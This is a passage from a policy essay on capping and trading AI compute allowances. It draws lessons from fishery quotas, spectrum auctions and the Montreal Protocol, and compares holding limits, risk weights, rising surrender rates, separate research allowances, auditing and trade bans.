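Some concentration in fishing is useful. When anyone may catch fish until the total runs out, owners buy faster boats to catch fish before others do, and the fleet becomes larger than it needs to be. Once each owner has a guaranteed share, two owners can put their quotas on one boat, sell the other, and catch as many fish as before at a lower cost. A fall in the number of boats or owners is therefore not evidence of market power.

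*Insights into the performance of Iceland´s ITQ system* (Byrne, 2021) found that quota ownership had become more concentrated over time, though the degree varied widely by species. For pelagic species, which live in open water, concentration had reached levels associated with market power, meaning a large owner's ability to change the terms on which others buy, sell or work. Most Icelandic fish is exported and competes with fish from elsewhere, so the arguments against concentration have mostly been about power over local communities and newcomers. Byrne suggests that the government weigh this power against the savings from large-scale fishing when it reviews its limits on ownership.

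Alaska's halibut fishery shows that many owners can leave a market without anyone becoming dominant. By the early 1990s, so many boats were racing for halibut that regulators opened the main fishing grounds for only two or three days a year. Tradable quotas replaced the race in 1995, and the season grew to about eight months. Roughly 4,800 people and companies received halibut quota at the start, and fewer than 3,000 held any by the early 2010s. The number of sablefish quota holders fell less, from about 1,050 to about 850.

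Alaska had strict ownership limits from the start. A holder may generally own no more than 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the halibut quota, depending on the area, and no more than 1 percent of the sablefish quota. Most quota buyers must also be on board when their quota is fished, which makes it hard for a distant company to build up a fleet. So although around two-fifths of halibut holders left, the largest remaining holders are far smaller than Iceland's.

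New Zealand, which introduced tradable quotas widely in 1986, allowed much larger holdings. The original limits were 20 percent of a stock for inshore fish and 35 percent for deepwater fish. Parliament later raised the limit to 45 percent for several deepwater species. In *Consolidation and control in the New Zealand quota managed inshore fishery*, Stewart, Moriarity and Yandle describe how quota and catch gradually became more concentrated, especially in deep water. They count companies with the same directors as one owner, which avoids part of the problem Iceland has with its limit.

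Concentrating compute resembles removing surplus boats if the smaller laboratories were duplicating other developers' work. For example, if three developers spend most of their compute training nearly identical models, combining two of them could save a lot of work. Buying up fishing quota doesn't increase the total catch, because the government has fixed it. Buying up compute allowances doesn't increase total compute either, but the comparison fails because the buyer may be able to train a more capable model than anyone could have trained before the sale.

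Fish quotas also give their owners an interest in conservation, since a healthy stock makes every share more valuable. If overfishing reduces future catches, an owner with 12 percent of the quota bears about 12 percent of the loss, and an owner with a larger share has more reason to be careful. By contrast, a developer with a large share of the world's compute would bear only a small part of the harm from a global disaster.

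### Mobile spectrum in the United States

Radio spectrum is a closer comparison to compute than fish are, because a mobile phone company can hurt its rivals by buying spectrum. A company needs licences to carry its customers' calls and data, and useful frequencies are limited. Frequencies below one gigahertz are especially valuable because their signals travel far and pass through walls well. By 2013 the two largest carriers, Verizon and AT&T, held most of the licences for them.

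The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American spectrum, was preparing to buy frequencies back from television stations and auction them to mobile companies. In April 2013 the Justice Department warned the FCC that the highest bids might not reflect the best use of the spectrum. It distinguished a licence's "use value" from its "foreclosure value". It argued that the FCC should make sure the smaller national carriers, Sprint and T-Mobile, had a chance to acquire low frequencies.

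The FCC adopted such a rule in 2014. It reserved up to 30 megahertz in each area, depending on how much spectrum the television stations gave up. A national carrier that already held at least 45 megahertz of the suitable low-frequency spectrum in an area, about a third of the total, could bid only for the unreserved licences there. The FCC also said it would look more closely at later purchases that took a carrier above about a third of that spectrum.

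The auction ran from March 2016 to March 2017 and sold 70 megahertz for about $19.8 billion.

| Bidder | Amount bid for licences won |
|---|---|
| T-Mobile | $8.0 billion |
| Dish | $6.2 billion |
| Comcast | $1.7 billion |
| AT&T | $0.9 billion |
| Verizon | None |

T-Mobile won about 45 percent of the spectrum sold, and Sprint did not take part. A smaller carrier got the low frequencies it lacked, so the rule appeared to work well, but the two leaders bought little even of the spectrum that anyone could bid for. The reserve may have discouraged them, because they could no longer shut T-Mobile out by outbidding it. They may also have had enough low-frequency spectrum already. The results don't show how much the leaders would have bid without the reserve, so the auction is weak evidence about the size of foreclosure value.

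Later deals changed who controlled the spectrum. T-Mobile merged with Sprint in 2020, reducing the number of national carriers from four to three. In 2025, Dish's parent company, EchoStar, agreed to sell AT&T its licences in this band, along with others, for about $23 billion. The resale would give AT&T far more of this spectrum than it chose to buy at the auction eight years earlier.

Much of this applies to compute. A regulator selling allowances would also face bidders who gain when their rivals go without, and it couldn't tell how much of a bid was foreclosure value. The companies could also resell allowances or merge after the auction. The FCC, though, wanted to strengthen competitors. A government might not want to do that if it feared that a race between several AI developers would end in catastrophe, a fear that doesn't arise with phone networks. Spectrum licences also last for years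 (the ones in this auction had an initial term of twelve), so keeping them from a rival costs less than it would with annual compute allowances.

### Transfers between states under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits each country's production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it lets countries transfer part of their production limit to one another. Two countries that make a transfer must keep their combined production within their combined limits and notify the treaty's secretariat. Transfers were meant to allow what the treaty calls "industrial rationalization", in which a country could close a small, inefficient factory and let a larger one abroad make the same amount.

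At first, at least one of the two countries in a transfer had to be a small producer, meaning it made less than 25,000 tonnes of the main CFCs in 1986, weighted by the damage they do to ozone. Governments dropped this condition in 1990. The Protocol therefore barred only transfers between large producers, and only in the early years, although Hahn and Stavins write that it did not allow trade across countries.

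The US CFC market was highly concentrated from the start. Du Pont had 49 percent of domestic production, and together with Allied Signal it had 75 percent. The Environmental Protection Agency considered giving production permits to importers as well, to weaken the two companies' control over the price, but decided that this would make the market too expensive to run. Nobody seems to have measured whether the two companies used that control.

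The Protocol shows that states can agree to trade shares of a strict limit, even when the trade expands one country's industry and shrinks another's. But a tonne of a given CFC does the same damage to the ozone layer wherever it is made, and the treaty weights different chemicals by how destructive they are. A country that gave up its production limit did not have to fear what the buyer would do with it. A CFC factory also gave its owner no military advantage, and substitutes were already being developed.

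American law includes a safeguard that would be more useful for compute. When the United States transfers CFC production rights abroad, its new limit must be the lowest of the treaty limit, the domestic limit and its average production over the previous three years, minus the amount transferred. Suppose a country is allowed to produce 100 units but makes only 60, and it transfers 20. The safeguard would lower its limit to 40, so the 20 units made by the buyer would not increase total production. Otherwise, the country could go on making 60 while the buyer made 20 more.

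The same problem would arise if a treaty divided a compute cap evenly among countries. Many would receive allowances for far more chips than they had. They would lose little by selling the spare allowances, and the leading developers could use them immediately, so trade would both concentrate compute and increase how much is in use.

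## Trading rules that limit how much one buyer can hold

The American safeguard on CFC transfers stops a sale from raising total production, but it doesn't affect who ends up with the allowances. A regulator who wants some of the gains from trade without a dominant buyer has to restrict purchases. We can use the three-developer example to test several such restrictions. It starts with 90 units split evenly among developers with weights of 10, 3 and 1, and free trade changes the split to 63, 20 and 7.

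### Holding limits

Under a holding limit, no buyer may hold more than a set share of all allowances, as in Iceland's and Alaska's fisheries. With a limit of 40 percent, the leader must stop at 36 units. The middle developer would then want about 40 units, but the limit stops it at 36 too, and the smallest developer keeps 18.

| Holding limit | Leader | Middle | Smallest | Price | Share of gains from trade kept |
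|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 20 | 7 | 0.0065 | 100% |
| 60% | 54 | 27 | 9 | 0.0048 | 93% |
| 50% | 45 | 33 | 12 | 0.0038 | 74% |
| 40% | 36 | 36 | 18 | 0.0024 | 41% |
| One-third | 30 | 30 | 30 | No trade | 0% |

A loose limit that lowers the leader's holdings from 63 units to 54 reduces the gains from trade by only 7 percent, because the last units the leader buys in a free market are worth little more to it than to the sellers. A 40 percent limit prevents much more valuable trades and reduces the gains by about 60 percent.

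The smallest developer bears about two-thirds of that loss. Its gain from trade falls from 0.085 to 0.007 because it sells fewer units at a much lower price. The leader's gain falls less, from 0.094 to 0.062. If the government auctioned the allowances, a 40 percent limit would cut its auction revenue, and any public dividend paid from it, by 63 percent.

The regulator also has to decide what the limit is a percentage of. A limit of 40 percent of all AI compute would let even OpenAI, probably the largest user at the end of 2025, roughly triple its share. A limit based only on frontier developers' compute would restrict buyers much sooner.

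The leader in the example could get around the 40 percent limit with one affiliate. If it controls a second company with its own limit of 36 units, the two may hold 72 together, more than the 63 the leader wants. Iceland's test for affiliates, ownership of at least half, would be far too lenient here, since a developer could fund a smaller laboratory and direct its research while owning less than half of it.

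Cloud rental makes the limit even easier to avoid. If chip owners hold the allowances, a developer can rent from several cloud companies that are each below the limit. Anthropic already rents from both Google and SpaceX. The limit therefore has to apply to the user of the compute instead of the owner.

Even then, two developers with 36 units each could form a joint venture and train one model with 72. The regulator could count all of a venture's compute toward each partner's limit, but this would also discourage joint safety projects. A developer could also pay another company to run experiments and send back the results. Larsen and Dean list the use of outside compute among the loopholes that worry them most in their own scheme, partly because a company can use it without explicitly deceiving anyone.

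Saved allowances also need a rule, because Bornstein and Bedi would let companies keep unused allowances for later years. If the limit applied only to what a developer acquired each year, the leading developer could acquire 36 units a year, use 30 a year for five years, and have 66 to use in the sixth.

### Risk weights

A regulator might care more about how carefully the leader works than about its size. Under Christoph's risk multiplier, a developer with strong safeguards needs fewer allowances for the same compute. Suppose the leader has the best safety record and needs only half an allowance per unit of compute, while the others need a whole one.

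If w is the number of allowances a developer needs per unit, it buys compute until

k·v·x^(−(k+1)) = w·b

where b is again the price of an allowance. Halving w has the same effect on the leader as halving the price would.

| Rule | Leader | Middle | Smallest | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One allowance per unit for everyone | 63 | 20 | 7 | 90 |
| Half an allowance per unit for the leader | 125 | 20 | 7 | 152 |
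| The same discount, rescaled to keep the total at 90 | 74 | 12 | 4 | 90 |
| The same discount, rescaled to keep the leader at 63 | 63 | 10 | 4 | 77 |

The leader holds about as many allowances as before, but each now covers two units. Its compute doubles, and the total rises to 152 units, although the regulator has still issued only 90 allowances. The cap now limits risk-weighted compute, so the amount of physical compute depends on the evaluators' scores.

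The discount would be fine if the scores were right and danger rose in proportion to compute. If the leader's safeguards halved the danger of each unit, 125 units with those safeguards would be about as dangerous as 63 ordinary ones. But if danger rises with the square of a developer's compute, the discount roughly doubles the danger from the leader. The discount also fails if the safeguards prevent misuse by customers but the main danger is a loss of control during research.

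To keep physical compute at 90 units, the regulator can raise everyone's requirements by the same proportion, to about 0.85 allowances per unit for the leader and 1.69 for the others. But the leader still gains compute, and the others lose about 40 percent of theirs. Holding the leader at 63 units means requiring almost one allowance per unit from the leader and almost two from the others, which turns the leader's discount into a penalty on everyone else.

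*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes a related measure, modelled on how bank regulators weight assets by risk. It scales a model's training compute by how autonomously the model can act and how widely it is connected, and the result determines the model's safety requirements. Both factors are scored from 0 to 1 relative to the frontier, and a minimum score keeps a powerful model from counting as harmless just because its developer has isolated it. A similar minimum in a permit market would limit the discount.

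In a permit market, though, scoring developers relative to the frontier would loosen the cap as AI became more capable. When the most autonomous system became more autonomous, the other systems' scores would fall, and their developers would need fewer allowances.

The case for risk weights is that they give developers a reason to spend more on safety, which a plain holding limit does not. In the example, the half-price discount is worth about 0.28 to the leader, three times its gain from free trade, but would be worth only about 0.03 to the smallest developer. The developer with the most compute, whose safeguards probably matter most, therefore has the strongest incentive.

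Whether cheaper compute makes a developer safer is less clear. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A·S^α·p^(−θ), with p = B·P^β

Here S is compute used for safety, P is compute used for performance, and p is the resulting level of performance. α and β measure how effective these two uses of compute are, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A and B are constants.

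A developer that multiplies both kinds of compute by c multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by c^(α−θβ). If α and β are 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds by about 0.84. The developer uses twice as much compute on safety but is more likely to cause a disaster, because its system is harder to make safe.

With a very large discount, by contrast, the developer's rivals can hardly compete, so it can put its discounted compute into safety, and the chance of disaster falls toward zero. Jensen and colleagues halve the price for one developer in many of their examples, as in the three-developer example. They find that this discount often makes a disaster more likely when the developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals. When the developer is much more safety-conscious, the discount does more good than the same discount for a rival would,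 provided that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

These findings come from solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so they are not proven to hold in general. The model's discount also depends on who the developer is, whereas Christoph's would depend on what independent evaluators found. Jensen and colleagues leave for future work a discount conditional on the developer committing to a certain level of safety. Such a condition could keep the developer from spending all the extra compute on performance, at least if the evaluators could check that the developer had met it.

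Developers can also exploit differences in their risk weights. A developer that needs half an allowance per unit of compute can buy allowances, run the chips and rent the compute to a rival that needs a whole allowance per unit, and both can profit. To stop this, the regulator has to apply the weight of whoever uses the compute.

### Rising surrender rates

A regulator could instead let a developer grow as large as it likes but charge more allowances for each further unit. Suppose the first h units cost one allowance each. Beyond that, the next unit costs

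r(x) = (x/h)^g

allowances, where x is the developer's compute and g sets how steeply the rate rises. A developer above the threshold buys until

k·v·x^(−(k+1)) = b·(x/h)^g

which gives

x = (k·v·h^g / b)^(1/(k+1+g))

With k at 0.05 and g at 1, a developer that values compute ten times as highly as another uses only about three times as much, if both are above the threshold. Under ordinary trading it would use about nine times as much.

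In the three-developer example, with h at 30 and g at 1, the leader stops at about 49 units and surrenders 56 allowances for them, including 1.65 for the last unit. The others have 25 and 9 units. Total compute falls to 84 units because the leader's surcharge uses up allowances that would otherwise have covered six more. With g at 2, the leader would stop at about 44 units.

The rule with g at 1 keeps about 70 percent of the gains from trade. A holding limit that stopped the leader at the same 49 units would keep about 85 percent, because no allowances would go to the surcharge. But the rising rate is safer if the regulator has underestimated a valuable use of compute, because the leader can still buy more for it. The six units lost to the surcharge also do no harm if the regulator wanted less total compute anyway.

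But the rising rate gives developers more reason to split into affiliates, because any developer above 30 units saves allowances by doing so, while a holding limit affects only developers that have reached it. If the leader divided its 49 units equally between two affiliates, they would need 49 allowances in total instead of 56. The smallest developer could also use its lower rate to run computations for the leader. The regulator needs the same rules on affiliates and rental as under a holding limit, and has to enforce them against more companies.

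### Separate allowances for training and for serving customers

Under the rules described so far, a developer may use its allowances for anything. Because the worry is mostly about research, the regulator could issue one kind of allowance for research and training and another for serving customers, and forbid exchanging one for the other. Bornstein and Bedi's inference-only cap would be half of such a scheme.

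Suppose that 30 of the 90 units are reserved for research. If the developers value research compute in the same proportions as before, trade still gives the leader 70 percent of it, or 21 units. Even if the leader bought every research allowance, it would have only 30 units. Without separate research allowances, it could switch all 63 of its units to research at any time.

The drawback of separate allowances is that a laboratory can no longer move compute to the more valuable use. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and other uses. With separate allowances, a laboratory couldn't move chips from customers to follow up a promising discovery, or from research to serve a surge in customers.

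Someone also has to choose the size of each class. Gan studies a similar choice, whether to take extra compute for safety research from customers or from research that makes models more capable. Slowing that research delays both better models and the release of its chips to serve customers. In Gan's main case, taking compute from research sacrifices less for the same reduction in risk if customers would get less than 63.5 percent of the compute once the research was finished. If their share would be higher, it is better to take the compute from customers.

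Laboratories that already spend heavily on research lose less time when they give up some of their research compute. Gan cites one frontier laboratory whose 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the compute that research would later free. That favours a small research class, though the model includes only one laboratory and its main risk estimate comes from the AI Futures Project.

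### What the auditors would have to verify

Gan notes that cloud companies can already see whether a job is training or inference, but that is the wrong distinction to use, since much research also consists of running models. The auditor needs to know who requested the model's output and what they did with it.

Larsen and Dean propose logs that would record who requested each job that serves a customer and whether the results feed into training. Companies would publish their figures perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that they had counted as not advancing capabilities. This could expose a research programme that a company had labelled as something else, though a small one might not be sampled.

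Lifland says an auditor must check both that the visible chips do what the company claims and that the company has no other chips. He also warns that a company might do research through a publicly available model, either its own or a competitor's. The provider would record this work as ordinary customer requests, and it would use up service allowances.

The wider the price gap between research and service allowances, the more a company can save by passing off research as service. If a research allowance costs $3 per chip-hour and a service allowance costs $1, mislabeling a million hours saves $2 million. Small auditing errors could matter too. If an auditor could miss 6 percent of a developer's total compute, a leader with 63 units could hide almost four units of research, adding nearly a fifth to the 21 units of research it was allowed.

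Physical separation would make the check easier. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, puts research and customer service in different data centres. Service centres may run only approved models, and only verified outputs of those models may leave. Any AI that helps with AI research has to run in the research centres. To switch chips from customer service to research, a developer would then have to move them to another building, and inspectors could notice the move.

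Safety research is harder to separate from work on capabilities, because some research advances both. Lifland and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this problem in a scheme without trading. Each company would use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and 25 percent for transparent safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for secret work. Auditors would check that the company had published each safety project's code and results, with limited exceptions, rather than judge whether the project was about safety. A regulator could issue a third class of allowances with the same publication requirement.

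A fixed ceiling on the size of each training run could sit beside any of these trading rules.

### Set-asides, transfer approval and closed borders

If the government auctions allowances, it can reserve some for smaller developers, as the FCC did with mobile spectrum. Reserving 30 of the 90 units for the two smaller developers in the example would take only three units from the leader, because the smaller two would have bought 27 anyway. A reserve of 45 has the same effect as a 50 percent holding limit, leaving the developers with 45, 33 and 12 units.

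The winners of that reserve would want to resell, because they pay 0.0038 per unit and one more unit is worth 0.0092 to the leader. The reserve therefore needs a ban on resale to large developers. It also needs a check on who finances the bidders, since the leader could back a small company that qualifies. Without these rules, the leader would end up with the compute that small developers bought from the reserve and resold at a profit.

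A regulator could also review each large sale before it goes through. This is the most flexible rule, because the regulator can consider the buyer and its plans. In principle, it could stop the leading developer from buying more once another sale would do more harm than good. But nobody can measure the harm precisely, so much would depend on the regulator's judgement.

Reviews take time and give officials a lot of power over individual companies. They suit large contracts like Anthropic's rental of Colossus better than a market like Google's, where prices change every minute. A buyer could also avoid review by splitting its purchases into small ones or by taking over the seller. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* raises the related problem of how the public could tell whether a regulator is doing its job or punishing a company it dislikes. Publishing the evidence behind each decision would help,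 but companies might object that this would reveal their plans.

Blocking trade between blocs is simpler, since governments already control exports. In the earlier example with four developers in two blocs, this cut the largest holding by about a quarter and preserved about 72 percent of the gains from trade, because developers could still trade within their own bloc. But it did little for competition inside each bloc.

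The border between the two blocs would also have to stop compute rentals. Otherwise, a developer in one bloc could use a data centre in the other over the internet, with the data centre's owner supplying the allowances. A third country could also buy from one bloc and rent compute to the other.

### Would shared research narrow the bids?

All the rules above restrict what developers may buy. Plan A instead tries to make developers more alike by publishing nearly all their research, though model weights and some data would stay secret. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that an AI company's main protection from competitors is its better algorithms, so publishing them would let others catch up. It roughly estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would become known outside the data centres, compared with about 14 percent under the strictest secrecy it considers.

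Whether publishing the leader's algorithms narrows the gap between bids depends on how profit rises with performance. Suppose two developers have 90 units of compute to trade between them and differ only in their algorithms, the leader's being twice as efficient. If profit rises steeply, so that doubling either compute or efficiency raises it by 41 percent, the leader ends up with 60 units and the follower with 30. Publishing the algorithms brings both to 45. But if profit rises only in proportion to the fall in the model's loss, the leader has about 44 units before publication and the follower about 46, so publishing barely changes the split.

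Algorithms may also account for less of a leader's advantage than Plan A assumes. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effects of training compute, techniques shared across the field, and each developer's own methods. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. Developers' own methods mattered more for smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

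Published research would therefore help a small laboratory more with building a good small model than with matching the leader. It could even make the leader bid more for compute, because once everyone has the same algorithms, a company has few other ways to stay ahead. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company is likely to remain dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

The same algorithm can also be worth more to a developer with more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The older design needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They concluded that most of the efficiency gains they could account for between 2017 and 2023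 came from changes that help more at larger scales, though they trained only small models and extrapolated from them.

An algorithm that rewards scale can raise or lower the leader's share. In the basic three-developer model, a higher k makes compute reduce loss faster but slightly lowers the leader's share. With a steep profit curve, the leader's share rises instead. Suppose profit rises with the square root of compute and one developer values profit twice as highly as another. The developer that values profit more ends up with 80 percent of their combined compute. If a new algorithm raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6, its share rises to 85 percent.

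A cap could eventually change which algorithms researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found so many algorithms suited to large runs because they kept enlarging their runs. Under a long-term limit on compute, they might get better at using small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. That would help smaller developers more than larger ones, but probably not in the first year or two of a cap.

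Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of making compute more productive: more developers can reach a given level of performance, and every developer can reach a higher level than before. A follower can then build today's leading model, but by then the leader has built a better one. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a more hopeful long-run forecast, in which smaller developers eventually catch up as long as some progress is shared, though more slowly if leaders keep their best methods secret.

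Pilz and colleagues also find that the leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Plan A's halt in the mid-2030s would act as a legal ceiling. Shared research would let followers catch up while the leader waited at that ceiling. The leader would then have less reason to bid for training compute, but just as much reason to bid for chips to run copies of its models.

Publishing more directly reduces what companies bid for experiments, because a company gains less by paying for an experiment if rivals can copy the discovery immediately. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* therefore predicts that companies would stop racing for better algorithms. Publishing does much less to reduce bids for the final training run or for serving customers, because a company that trains a model keeps its weights. The plan would also let anyone buy compute in the research centres and run experiments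 on the newest models, which would bring universities and other new bidders into the market.

### When a cap with no trade does better

The three-developer example gives a rough test if we assume that harm rises with the largest holding. Free trade is worse than no trade if each unit added to that holding does more than about 0.0058 of harm. A well-chosen holding limit still beats a ban until the harm per unit reaches about 0.0155, because the first few units traded bring by far the largest gains. Above 0.0155, even those first trades do more harm than good, and the regulator should ban trade.

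That threshold is about 2.4 times the free-trade price of an allowance. Under the earlier assumptions about chip-hour prices, trading volume and the cost of a catastrophe, it corresponds to an added catastrophe risk of about one in 3,500 per year. Someone who believes a dominant developer makes catastrophe even slightly more likely could easily think the added risk is higher than that. But someone who thinks a clear leader makes the race safer would want neither the ban nor the limit.

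A holding limit can also prevent dangerous projects as well as a ban on trading does, if the regulator knows how much compute such a project needs. If it needs 40 units, a limit of 36 prevents it and keeps 41 percent of the gains from trade. But if better algorithms reduce the requirement to 35 units, two developers can run such a project under the limit, while none can under an even split without trade. When the dangerous amount is uncertain and falling, the extra safety margin from banning trade may be worth more than the gains from allowing it.

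A ban on transferring allowances is also easier to enforce than most of the other rules, because every transfer is a violation. The auditor only has to check that each holder has used no more than its own allotment, without judging a developer's safeguards or whether a sale is good for competition. Developers can still get around the ban through mergers, rented chips and joint research.

The simplicity of a ban on trading matters most for a cap meant to last only a year or two. The gains from trade would have little time to build up, and companies might find the loopholes in a complicated rule before the regulator closed them. Over a longer period, a ban becomes more wasteful because it leaves compute with companies that no longer have much use for it and gives newcomers none. The regulator would then have to reassign allowances itself, which would require knowing what each developer could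 do with them.
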